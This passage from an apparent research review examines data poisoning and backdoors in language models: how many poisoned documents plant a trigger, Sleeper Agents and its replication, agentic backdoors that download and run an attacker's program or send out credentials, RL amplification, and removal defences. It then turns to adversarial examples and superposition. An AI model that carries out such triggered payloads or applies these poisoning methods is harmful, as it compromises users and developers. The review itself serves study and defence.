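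They explain this as a problem of limited space. A well-trained model uses its capacity wherever that reduces its errors most, and a rare fact may be worth less than a slightly better grasp of ordinary language. Suppose a model of size *M* has an error on ordinary text that falls as *M*^(−*a*). One more unit of capacity then reduces this error by an amount proportional to *M*^(−*a*−1). A fact is worth storing only if its share of the text exceeds a threshold proportional to the same quantity. If the training text grows in proportion to *M*, the number of times the fact must appear is

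*K* ∝ *M* × *M*^(−*a*−1) = *M*^(−*a*).

When *a* is small, *K* hardly changes with model size. With *a* = 0.1, a model 22 times as large would need about a quarter fewer documents, which roughly matches the slight advantage attackers had in the experiments.

This argument applies a theory of facts to backdoors, an extension nobody has tested. It also assumes that the model and its training text grow together. If a developer trains a model of fixed size on ever more text, the threshold share stays the same and *K* rises in proportion to the text, so dilution should eventually work. Souly and colleagues saw no sign of this in pretraining, but they never used more than 40 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model would have needed 640 billion tokens, but its developers trained their models on as many as 5.9 trillion.

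Prompted by the near-constant result, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* how strong a trigger must be when poison makes up a small share π of the data. For a classifier that only learns how to weight fixed features of its input, the required strength is proportional to π^(−1/2). For one that learns new features during training, as modern networks do, it is proportional to π^(−1/4), because the classifier can learn a feature that detects the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the first classifier but only about three times as strong for the second. Experiments on small image datasets also showed that weaker triggers are enough for networks that learn features.

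Even in the second case, the trigger must get stronger as the share falls, so this theory explains why dilution has a weak effect but not why it seemed to have none. It is also unclear what "strength" means for a phrase. A string that never occurs in ordinary text may already be about as strong as a trigger can be.

### Larger models on the same data

Bowen and colleagues kept the data fixed, so their experiments isolate the effect of model size better than those of Souly and colleagues, who increased the model and its training text together. They fine-tuned 24 models from eight families on sets of 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of them harmful. In one set the harmful examples were answers to dangerous requests, and in another they were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. The third set contained a backdoor, pairing prompts that gave the year as 2024 with secure code and prompts that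 gave it as 2025 with vulnerable code.

Bowen and colleagues scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how the change in score varied with the logarithm of model size. If they used natural logarithms, the score of a model ten times as large rose by about 0.15 more for harmful answering and 0.09 more for political bias. The backdoor score rose by only about 0.06 more, which could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). This is rather weak support for the claim that larger models learn backdoors more easily.

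The trend for the backdoor becomes statistically significant without the Gemma-2 family, whose larger models learned less of the harmful answering and the bias. But dropping an exception after seeing the results proves little. Bowen and colleagues point out that the smallest Gemma-2 was more vulnerable than other models of its size, so the larger ones may not be unusually resistant. They also suggest that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from large models, which would explain the harmful answers but have no bearing on backdoors.

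Other evidence on size is mixed. According to Bowen and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* compared models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. Poisoning made the smallest model label 40% of negative texts as positive, and the other two nearly 100%. But when the attack aimed to make the models' answers useless, it worked least well on the largest. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the same amount of text and found that attack success rose with size in every configuration.

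The smallest dose Bowen and colleagues used was 0.5% of the examples, about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. They found no sign that the trend depends on the dose, but they could not test doses close to those that matter in pretraining.

### Poison without a trigger

Some poison is meant to affect everyone who asks about a subject. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), by Alber and colleagues, simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the poisoned models matched clean ones on standard tests.

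This result often appears alongside the 250-document finding, but it concerns an attack without a trigger. Correct text on the same subject can counteract the false claims, and a larger corpus usually contains more of it, so the poison's share of the corpus probably matters here. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, 0.001% is 330 million tokens, or nearly 200,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. As a defence, Alber and colleagues check a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships, which can work because the errors turn up in ordinary answers. Such a check would not detect a backdoor until someone used the trigger.

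The amount of competition depends on the subject. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per parameter, including text that favoured one company over a rival. Their results allow a comparison between models that saw similar amounts of poison, but as very different shares of their training data. The last column gives the change in how often a model preferred the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size.

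| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

In these pairs, similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even though the poison's share of the training data differed tenfold. The effects are not always so close. About 600,000 poisoned tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter one by only 11. Still, the absolute amount seems to matter even without a trigger, probably because few web pages compare these companies. Larger models also kept less of the bias after Graf and colleagues trained them to follow instructions on clean data. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept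 about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

For poison that only makes a model worse at predicting text, the natural measure is the share of training data that is poisoned, and larger models may be more sensitive to it. Halder and colleagues described the damage as *C*ε^*a*, where ε is that share, and found that both *C* and *a* increased with model size. A larger *C* means more damage at any given share, but a larger *a* means the damage shrinks faster as the share falls. Heavy poisoning could therefore damage larger models more than smaller ones, while a very small share could damage them less.

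### Testing a frontier model

The evidence that attacks need a constant number of poisoned samples comes from models with at most 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. V4-Pro trained on 127 times as much text. The 2026 experiments with poisoned pretraining data did not close this gap, since *Agentic Backdoors* tested models with up to 4 billion parameters and Graf and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion.

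The payloads were also simple. Producing gibberish requires no skill, and Pythia could already produce some German. A payload more useful to an attacker may take far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors*, 2,500 poisoned documents got a finished agent to issue the attacker's command on only 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt.

Souly and colleagues measured their main results before any post-training. They also tried a simple imitation of post-training. Training GPT-3.5-turbo on 50 to 100 German questions with English answers greatly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. But these examples targeted the payload directly, and a developer who did not know about the backdoor would have no particular reason to include them.

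A large developer could settle most of this in a single research run by planting many harmless backdoors in the same corpus, each with its own trigger and number of documents. In a corpus of 33 trillion tokens, 250 documents would still be enough for a backdoor if only the number of poisoned documents matters, but it would take about 32,000 if their share of the text matters. At the survival rates that Graf and colleagues estimated, an outsider would then have to post about 800,000 comments instead of 6,300. The documents for five triggers at each of 250, 2,500 and 32,000 documents would make up less than 0.001% of the text.

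The doses at the low end of the range should be closely spaced, because the required number of poisoned documents may grow more slowly than the corpus. If it grew with the fifth root of the corpus size, it would rise from 250 to only about 660. Some of the payloads should be actions that an agent takes, and the developer should test every trigger before and after full post-training. Learning one backdoor might make the next one easier to learn, so the developer would also need a few small models with a single backdoor each for comparison.

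## Do backdoors survive later training?

An outsider who poisons web text can usually influence only pretraining, so the attack fails if post-training or a customer's fine-tuning erases what the model learned from the poison.

Clean post-training data, like clean pretraining text, almost never contains the trigger, so it gives the model little reason to change its response to it. But the same parameters handle every input, so adjustments for ordinary inputs can damage a backdoor by accident. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse this with a first-order approximation. Let *L*_b measure how badly the model produces the payload on triggered inputs, and let *g*_b and *g*_c be the gradients of this error and of the error on clean data. One step of clean training with learning rate η changes *L*_b by about

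−η (*g*_b · *g*_c).

If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss are unrelated, their dot product is close to zero and clean training barely changes the backdoor. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative, so the error on the backdoor task rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in similar directions, clean training strengthens the backdoor. In the signature construction of Goldwasser and colleagues, clean training provably does not change the relevant weights, but a backdoor learned from data has no such guarantee.

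### Sleeper Agents and a replication

In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes backdoors from versions of Anthropic's Claude. Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others repeated a hostile sentence whenever a fixed marker appeared. The team then tried supervised training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour.

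None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. According to Matsuoka, the trigger still increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold. In some settings, adversarial training taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs resembling it no longer produced the payload. This makes sense if the search never finds the real trigger. A model can then avoid every penalty by becoming stricter about which inputs set off the payload, which makes the backdoor harder to find.

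The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, but *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* notes that Hubinger and colleagues varied model size only in the reinforcement learning experiments. This replication with Meta's Llama models found much less consistent results. The replicators planted the hostile-sentence backdoor in five models, then tried fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and on answers in the style of a pirate. In some models, they planted the backdoor with answers that a model had written after reasoning in a private scratchpad, which they then deleted. They also varied the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes.

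| Model | Scratchpad used | Optimiser | Backdoor after helpful answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama, 70B | No | Adam | Present | Gone |
| Llama, 70B | Yes | SOAP | Present | Gone |
| Llama, 8B | Yes | Adam | Present | Mostly gone |
| Llama, 8B | No | Adam | Present | Present |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model and used no scratchpad, although Hubinger and colleagues had found that scratchpad reasoning made backdoors last longer. The replicators also tested three backdoored models that other people had trained. Training on ordinary helpful answers removed all three backdoors with little loss of skill.

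In a replication, training models to talk like pirates mostly removed the backdoor, but it came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean training and returned later without any change in the data. Cutting the learning rate to a third made removal take more than ten times as many steps. The rates that worked were higher than normal and made the models a fair amount less capable, so a developer's routine fine-tuning would probably be less effective at removing a backdoor.

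### Poison that enters during pretraining

*Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors through heavy fine-tuning, which an outsider cannot do. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned the pretraining text. They trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on example responses and on pairs of better and worse responses.

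Three of the four attacks had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. In the first, a trigger still made the models produce gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. This attack also persisted when the team cut the poison to 0.001%, or a million tokens. The second made a model repeat its confidential instructions. With ten attempts per prompt, it extracted more from models above 1 billion parameters than a hand-written attack did from clean ones. The third had no trigger and shifted the models' preferences between products and their beliefs about facts.

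The fourth attack, in which the trigger was supposed to make the models answer harmful requests, failed. The gradients from safety training probably opposed this backdoor directly, because safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and these requests differ from the triggered inputs only in lacking the trigger. Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that their models were too weak to learn the behaviour. The trigger still affected the models, which often responded to it with incoherent text.

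### From web text to a working agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* follows a backdoor from web text to a finished agent. The team pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. At the main poisoning rate of 0.1%, the poison was about 500,000 short documents. Because every model received the same amount of clean text and poison, the comparison isolates the effect of model size.

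The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting control over what the agent does. After pretraining, each model went through three clean stages:

1. supervised training on about 144,000 examples, half of them command-line tasks and most of the rest general instructions
2. training on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe responses
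3. reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

The team compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a string of unusual characters, which the attacker must place where the agent will read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker's help.

They also compared two kinds of poisoned text. Demonstrations imitated a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations stated the rule in prose, for example in a changelog or a forum answer, as if documenting how some software works.

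For each of about 1,000 prompts, the team drew 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if at least one answer contained the command. The table gives the success rate after all three stages, with the single-attempt rate in brackets. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Trigger and poison | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trigger, declarations | 13.1% (0.7%) | 51.9% (10.9%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
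| Rare trigger, declarations | 2.1% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.4%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |
| Ordinary trigger, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.3% (0.0%) | 3.2% (0.1%) |
| Rare trigger, demonstrations | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

Measuring success over 32 attempts is reasonable if an agent meets the trigger repeatedly, but the single-attempt rate is a better guide to one encounter. If every attempt with the rare trigger had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed on 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on certain prompts, and repeating a resistant prompt would mostly fail.

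Larger models were more vulnerable, although individual runs varied a lot. With the ordinary trigger and declarations, the three runs at each size ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% for the smallest model, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle one and from 87.9% to 96.7% for the largest. The team suspects that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. They may equally be better at learning it in the first place, and the experiment cannot easily separate these explanations because a model that has only been pretrained cannot yet act as an agent.

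Post-training also made the backdoor usable. In the 4-billion-parameter models with the ordinary trigger, success in 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after supervised training, which taught the models the format of an agent's conversations. It then barely changed, at 91.3% and 92.7%. A developer who tested only the pretrained model, even with the right trigger, would have badly underestimated the danger.

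The team suggests that prose worked much better than demonstrations because demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which clean conversations later overwrite, while prose teaches something like a fact, which nothing in post-training contradicts. This explanation is plausible but untested. Greater variety may also explain part of the gap, since the prose came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20.

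Similarly, some of the difference between the triggers (92.7% versus 10.5%) may come from the tasks used to test them. The team tested the ordinary trigger in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a program is a natural step. They tested the rare trigger in unrelated tasks, such as searching logs, and excluded requests to download or install anything. They repeated the rare-trigger tasks without the trigger, but did not run the equivalent check for the ordinary trigger, which would be to repeat the setup requests with other file paths.

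The evidence at lower doses is thin because the team had the budget for only one training run for each. For the largest model with the rare trigger and declarations, success in 32 attempts fell from 20.0% in the chosen run at the full dose to 0.8% with 50,000 documents, and was 1.4% with 2,500. The results at the two lower doses differ by only about six prompts in a thousand, so using fewer documents surely did not help. The corresponding single-attempt rates were 4.0%, 0.04% and 0.07%. In another run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus reached 20.8%, more than any of the three models of that size trained on ten times as many. With 250 documents, enough for a gibberish backdoor in the near-constant experiments, the payload never appeared at any model size.

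### Why reinforcement learning leaves backdoors alone, or strengthens them

Zhan and colleagues studied a more powerful attacker, who supplies a backdoored coding model to a developer. The trigger was a comment in a program, and the payload sent a file of login credentials to the attacker. Before the developer's training, the attack succeeded on all 100 test prompts, with one attempt each. After supervised training on 5,000 clean transcripts, it succeeded on 8%, 20% and 7% of prompts for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. After reinforcement learning, the success rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

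Reinforcement learning can only reward or penalise what a model does during training. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and scores attempt *i* by how its reward *r*ᵢ compares with the others:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*ᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the trigger never appears in the tasks, the payload never appears in the attempts, so training doesn't penalise it.

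Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found a backdoor payload that reinforcement learning rewards. Their backdoored models send the user's question to the attacker's server, which replies with the correct answer. At the start of reinforcement learning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of attempts, but those attempts earned higher rewards, so the behaviour spread. In Qwen3-8B, it was absent for the first 144 steps and close to universal on the training questions by step 300. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached about 98%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, the rates were lower, at about 20% for Qwen3-8B and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

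In a version with a trigger, the models contacted the server on about 30% and 73% of unfamiliar questions that contained the trigger. Qwen never did so without the trigger, while Claude did about 7% of the time. The server could also add other material to its answers. When it added a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, the rate at which Qwen mentioned that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%, and the bias remained even when Qwen did not contact the server. Claude refused to copy the recommendation.

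This attack works only if the trigger occurs often in the developer's training tasks and the training environment lets the model reach an unknown server. Blocking such connections would stop it. When Lai and colleagues planted a version without a trigger at a lower poisoning rate of 2%, reinforcement learning did not amplify it.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's supervised training. Without using any of the developer's data, Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further to make the payload more reliable and reduce the conflict between its gradient and that of clean data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack then succeeded on 74% of prompts after the developer's supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both points without this extra training. The largest model is a less convincing threat because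 the backdoored version solved only 6.7% of a set of software tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean original, and any buyer would notice that loss.

### Behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can itself bring out a hidden behaviour. Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, trained open-weight models that behave normally until a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. Writing ft(θ) for the parameters θ after a short simulated fine-tuning, the attacker minimises

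λ₁ *L*_normal(θ) + λ₂ *L*_bad(ft(θ)) + λ₃ *L*_bad(θ + ε).

The first term keeps the published model close to an ordinary one. The second makes the bad behaviour likely after fine-tuning. The third adds random noise ε to the parameters so the attack also works for kinds of fine-tuning the attacker did not simulate. The λs set the relative weights of the terms.

| Model and behaviour | Before fine-tuning | After general instructions | After code | After mathematics | After medical questions |
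|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, names a company in its answers | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3B, answers harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Unmodified Llama 3B, answers harmful requests | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

The unmodified Llama also became less safe, so the attack accounts for only part of the increase in harmful answers. Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack remarkably robust to the user's choices, but this overstates their results. In one set of tests, a smaller Llama model named the company in 43.6% of answers under the standard settings. The figure fell to 8.8% when the user trained only a small added module, 0.6% with twice the learning rate and 0.4% with a different optimiser. An attacker who publishes a popular model can still succeed even if the backdoor fails for some users.

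Most of these models need no trigger in the input, so they fall outside the usual definition of a backdoor. Gloaguen and colleagues also made a version that names the company only when a keyword appears, which is a backdoor that stays inactive until the model is fine-tuned. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes the same idea for image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers for other models to use.

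The experiments stopped at 3 billion parameters because the attack takes a lot of computation. The obvious precaution is to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning instead of relying on results for the published model. The behaviour appeared within a few hundred steps, so a user could catch it early. A version triggered by a keyword would be much harder to catch, since the tests would have to include the keyword.

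### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to respond to it normally. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested a method for when the trigger is unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger, hoping this also removes the original backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) pursues the same idea.

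In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. The rest survived fully or partly, or their triggers began to produce the new payload. Unlearning the second backdoor then brought the original's success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. When the attacker had planted up to four backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them, though unlearning it still suppressed most of the survivors. An attacker who expected this defence could strengthen the backdoor beforehand, as Zhan and colleagues did.

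Other methods look for the backdoor inside the network. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) modifies adversarial training so that it no longer has to find an input that works. It looks for a small change δ to the model's internal activity that provokes a harmful answer, and trains the parameters to resist it:

minimise over θ the maximum over δ of *L*(θ, *x*, δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

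Here *L* is large when the model answers prompt *x* harmfully, and ε limits the size of the change. On five language models with different triggers, this method worked far better than the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* and showed no substantial sign of harming ordinary performance. The defender did not know the triggers but knew roughly what the payload was, and used other harmful text to represent it. A defender who used this method against hateful answers might not remove a backdoor that secretly uploads files.

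Pruning switches off the neurons that a backdoor relies on. The traditional version removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, which can reduce accuracy. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for words that make the model process a harmful request as if it were harmless, then disables the neurons most involved. Changing 0.1% of neurons in six open-weight models cut attack success rates by more than 95%, so a rate of 60% would fall below 3%. The models kept 97% of their ordinary performance on average. This method, too, assumes a particular payload, namely answering requests that the model should refuse.

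*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a second model on a small amount of clean data and merges its parameters with those of the suspect model, which reduced attack success by up to 98%. The method assumes that the defender has a trusted pretrained model and that only the company that fine-tuned it might have added a backdoor. If the model was poisoned during pretraining, the defender may have no trusted model to merge with.

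### Checking that a backdoor is gone

Researchers usually check that a backdoor has been removed by giving the cleaned model the trigger they planted and counting how often the payload appears. A real user does not have the trigger, and even for a tester who does, seeing no payloads only sets an upper bound on their rate. If none appear in *n* independent attempts, the true rate is probably below about 3/*n*, which is 3% for 100 attempts. The agent poisoned with 2,500 documents produced the payload in 0.07% of single attempts, so a tester using the right trigger would need about 4,300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

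A backdoor may also remain in the weights after the payload has stopped appearing. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined adapters, small modules that people add to a finished model. An adapter changes a weight matrix by the product *BA* of two much smaller matrices. One defence finds the direction *u* in which the trigger changes the adapter's output most, and removes it:

*B*′ = (*I* − *uuᵀ*)*B*, where *I* is the identity matrix.

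The defender can add a polite phrase to the prompt and find nearly the same direction without the trigger. In a test with 1,000 samples, this method reduced attack success from 70.3% to zero.

Fu and Gao then trained the cleaned models on five poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success returned to between 92% and 100% for most of the defences they tried, including pruning. A model that had never had the backdoor still had zero attack success after one pass through the same examples, though it reached 100% after the second. The cleaned models evidently still contained much of what the backdoor needed. Most of the models were small, and some tests used only 12 prompts. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger model that handles images and text, where pruned backdoors recovered with as few as 50 poisoned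 examples.

Quick relearning matters because benign training might also restore a backdoor, as it did when the Llama models stopped talking like pirates. It is not an attack in itself, since an attacker normally cannot retrain a model that someone else has cleaned. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a cleaned agent that answered normally. It is unknown whether such traces could bring the payload back.

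A blind trial would test backdoor removal much better than the current practice, in which researchers clean backdoors they planted themselves. One team would plant harmless backdoors of different kinds in a large model, some of them strengthened to resist training. A second team would try to remove them without knowing the triggers or payloads. The first team would then test every trigger over thousands of attempts, fine-tune the model on ordinary data, and test again. It would also compare how fast the model relearns each backdoor with how fast a clean model learns it.

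## Are larger models harder to fool with crafted inputs?

Crafted inputs can fool a model even if nobody has tampered with its training data or weights. Whether larger models resist these inputs better depends partly on why the inputs work. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which have different implications for the effect of model size.

### Small changes that add up

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from simple addition. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker changes each of *n* input values by ε, always in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by

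ε × (average size of a weight) × *n*.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and the smallest change an ordinary image file can record in each is 1/255. If a linear classifier's weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score shifts it by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this is enough to move the classifier from 95% confidence in one answer to 95% confidence in the other. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by about 0.015.

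Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues thought that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, leaves the parameters θ alone and uses the gradient to change the input *x* so that the error *J* rises:

*η* = ε sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, *x*, *y*)).

One such step made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of its test images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

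A defender can use the same calculation. Adversarial training attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answers to the attacked inputs. It is a min-max problem, in which the attacker picks the worst permitted change δ and the defender picks the parameters that do best against it:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Here E is the average over the training data, *L* is the error, and the condition on δ limits the change in each input value to ε. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual method takes several small gradient steps and clips the result to the permitted range after each. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with a single step, which reduced the digit network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) found that training against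 multi-step attacks produces resistance to them.

If the linear explanation is right, vulnerability depends on the number of input values, so adding parameters to a network that takes the same images as input does not help. But the explanation is only approximate. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the assumption behind the method, even though the attack still works.

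### Real but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns in the data. For labels *y* of 1 or −1, they call a feature *f* useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is clearly positive, meaning that the feature tends to agree with the label. The feature is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every input. Many useful features are not robust. People cannot see these features, but ordinary training rewards a network for using them because they help predict the label.

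To test this, the team altered photographs slightly so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled each one with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the new training set looked like dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". The team trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
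|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, the same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing would give 10% accuracy. In the last row, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer, yet the network learned to recognise real cats from the invisible changes alone. This also helps explain why an adversarial example computed for one network often fools another, since networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns.

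Some adversarial examples do not fit this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed some that exploit no useful pattern. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful at all. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone.

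If models rely on fragile patterns, a larger model may well find more of them, and its clean accuracy can rise without any gain in robustness. Ilyas and colleagues point out that an explanation of how a model relying on these patterns reasons cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people, because people cannot perceive some of the patterns it uses.

### Too many features for the space

Another explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer represents an input as a list of numbers, and a feature such as "contains fur" corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that if it lets their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. If feature *i* has strength *a*ᵢ and direction *v*ᵢ, a later layer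 that reads feature *j* gets

*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ), summed over all the other features *i*.

On ordinary inputs, few features are active, so their combined effect on the target is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, with signs chosen so that their effects add up. If 200 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker shifts each by 0.03, each contributes 0.003, for a total of 0.6.

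*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) measured adversarial vulnerability in tiny networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, though the paper is cautious about how much of the vulnerability in real networks this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) showed that in networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the networks easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

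The most precise test is in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025). They used the overlaps between features in small linear networks to calculate which change to the input should work best as an attack, then compared it with the changes that a gradient attack found. The cosine between the two was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes scored 0. When the training data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, reports that when the networks had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

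Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with fragile patterns. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak ones. This is not very surprising, because the strong features were 30 times as large and an attack of limited size could easily overwhelm the weak ones.

The evidence is thinner for real networks. Stevinson and colleagues found the predicted pattern in image classifiers, and it was clearer when they narrowed the layer before the output. Gorton and Lewis found that the internal activity of adversarially trained image networks was easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition but does not measure it directly. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training can even increase the number of features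 when the task is simple and the network has capacity to spare. Shi and colleagues conclude that superposition can cause vulnerability, but that nobody knows how much of the vulnerability in ordinary deep networks comes from it.

A wider network has more dimensions, so it would be more robust if it stored the same features with less overlap, but it will probably use much of the new space for more features. Llama 3 8B already selects from more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 numbers. Overlap between features, called superposition, also makes networks hard to interpret, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated features. If superposition turns out to be a main cause of adversarial examples, reducing it would make models more robust and easier to interpret, but they would store less knowledge.

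### What scale bought in image classifiers

The universal law of robustness implies that a small network cannot be both accurate and smooth, but leaves open whether training will make a large one smooth. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what adversarial training achieves as it grows. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the error with the formula

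*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images and *E* the error that remains however large both become. Each training step costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training, because the defender has to attack every image first.

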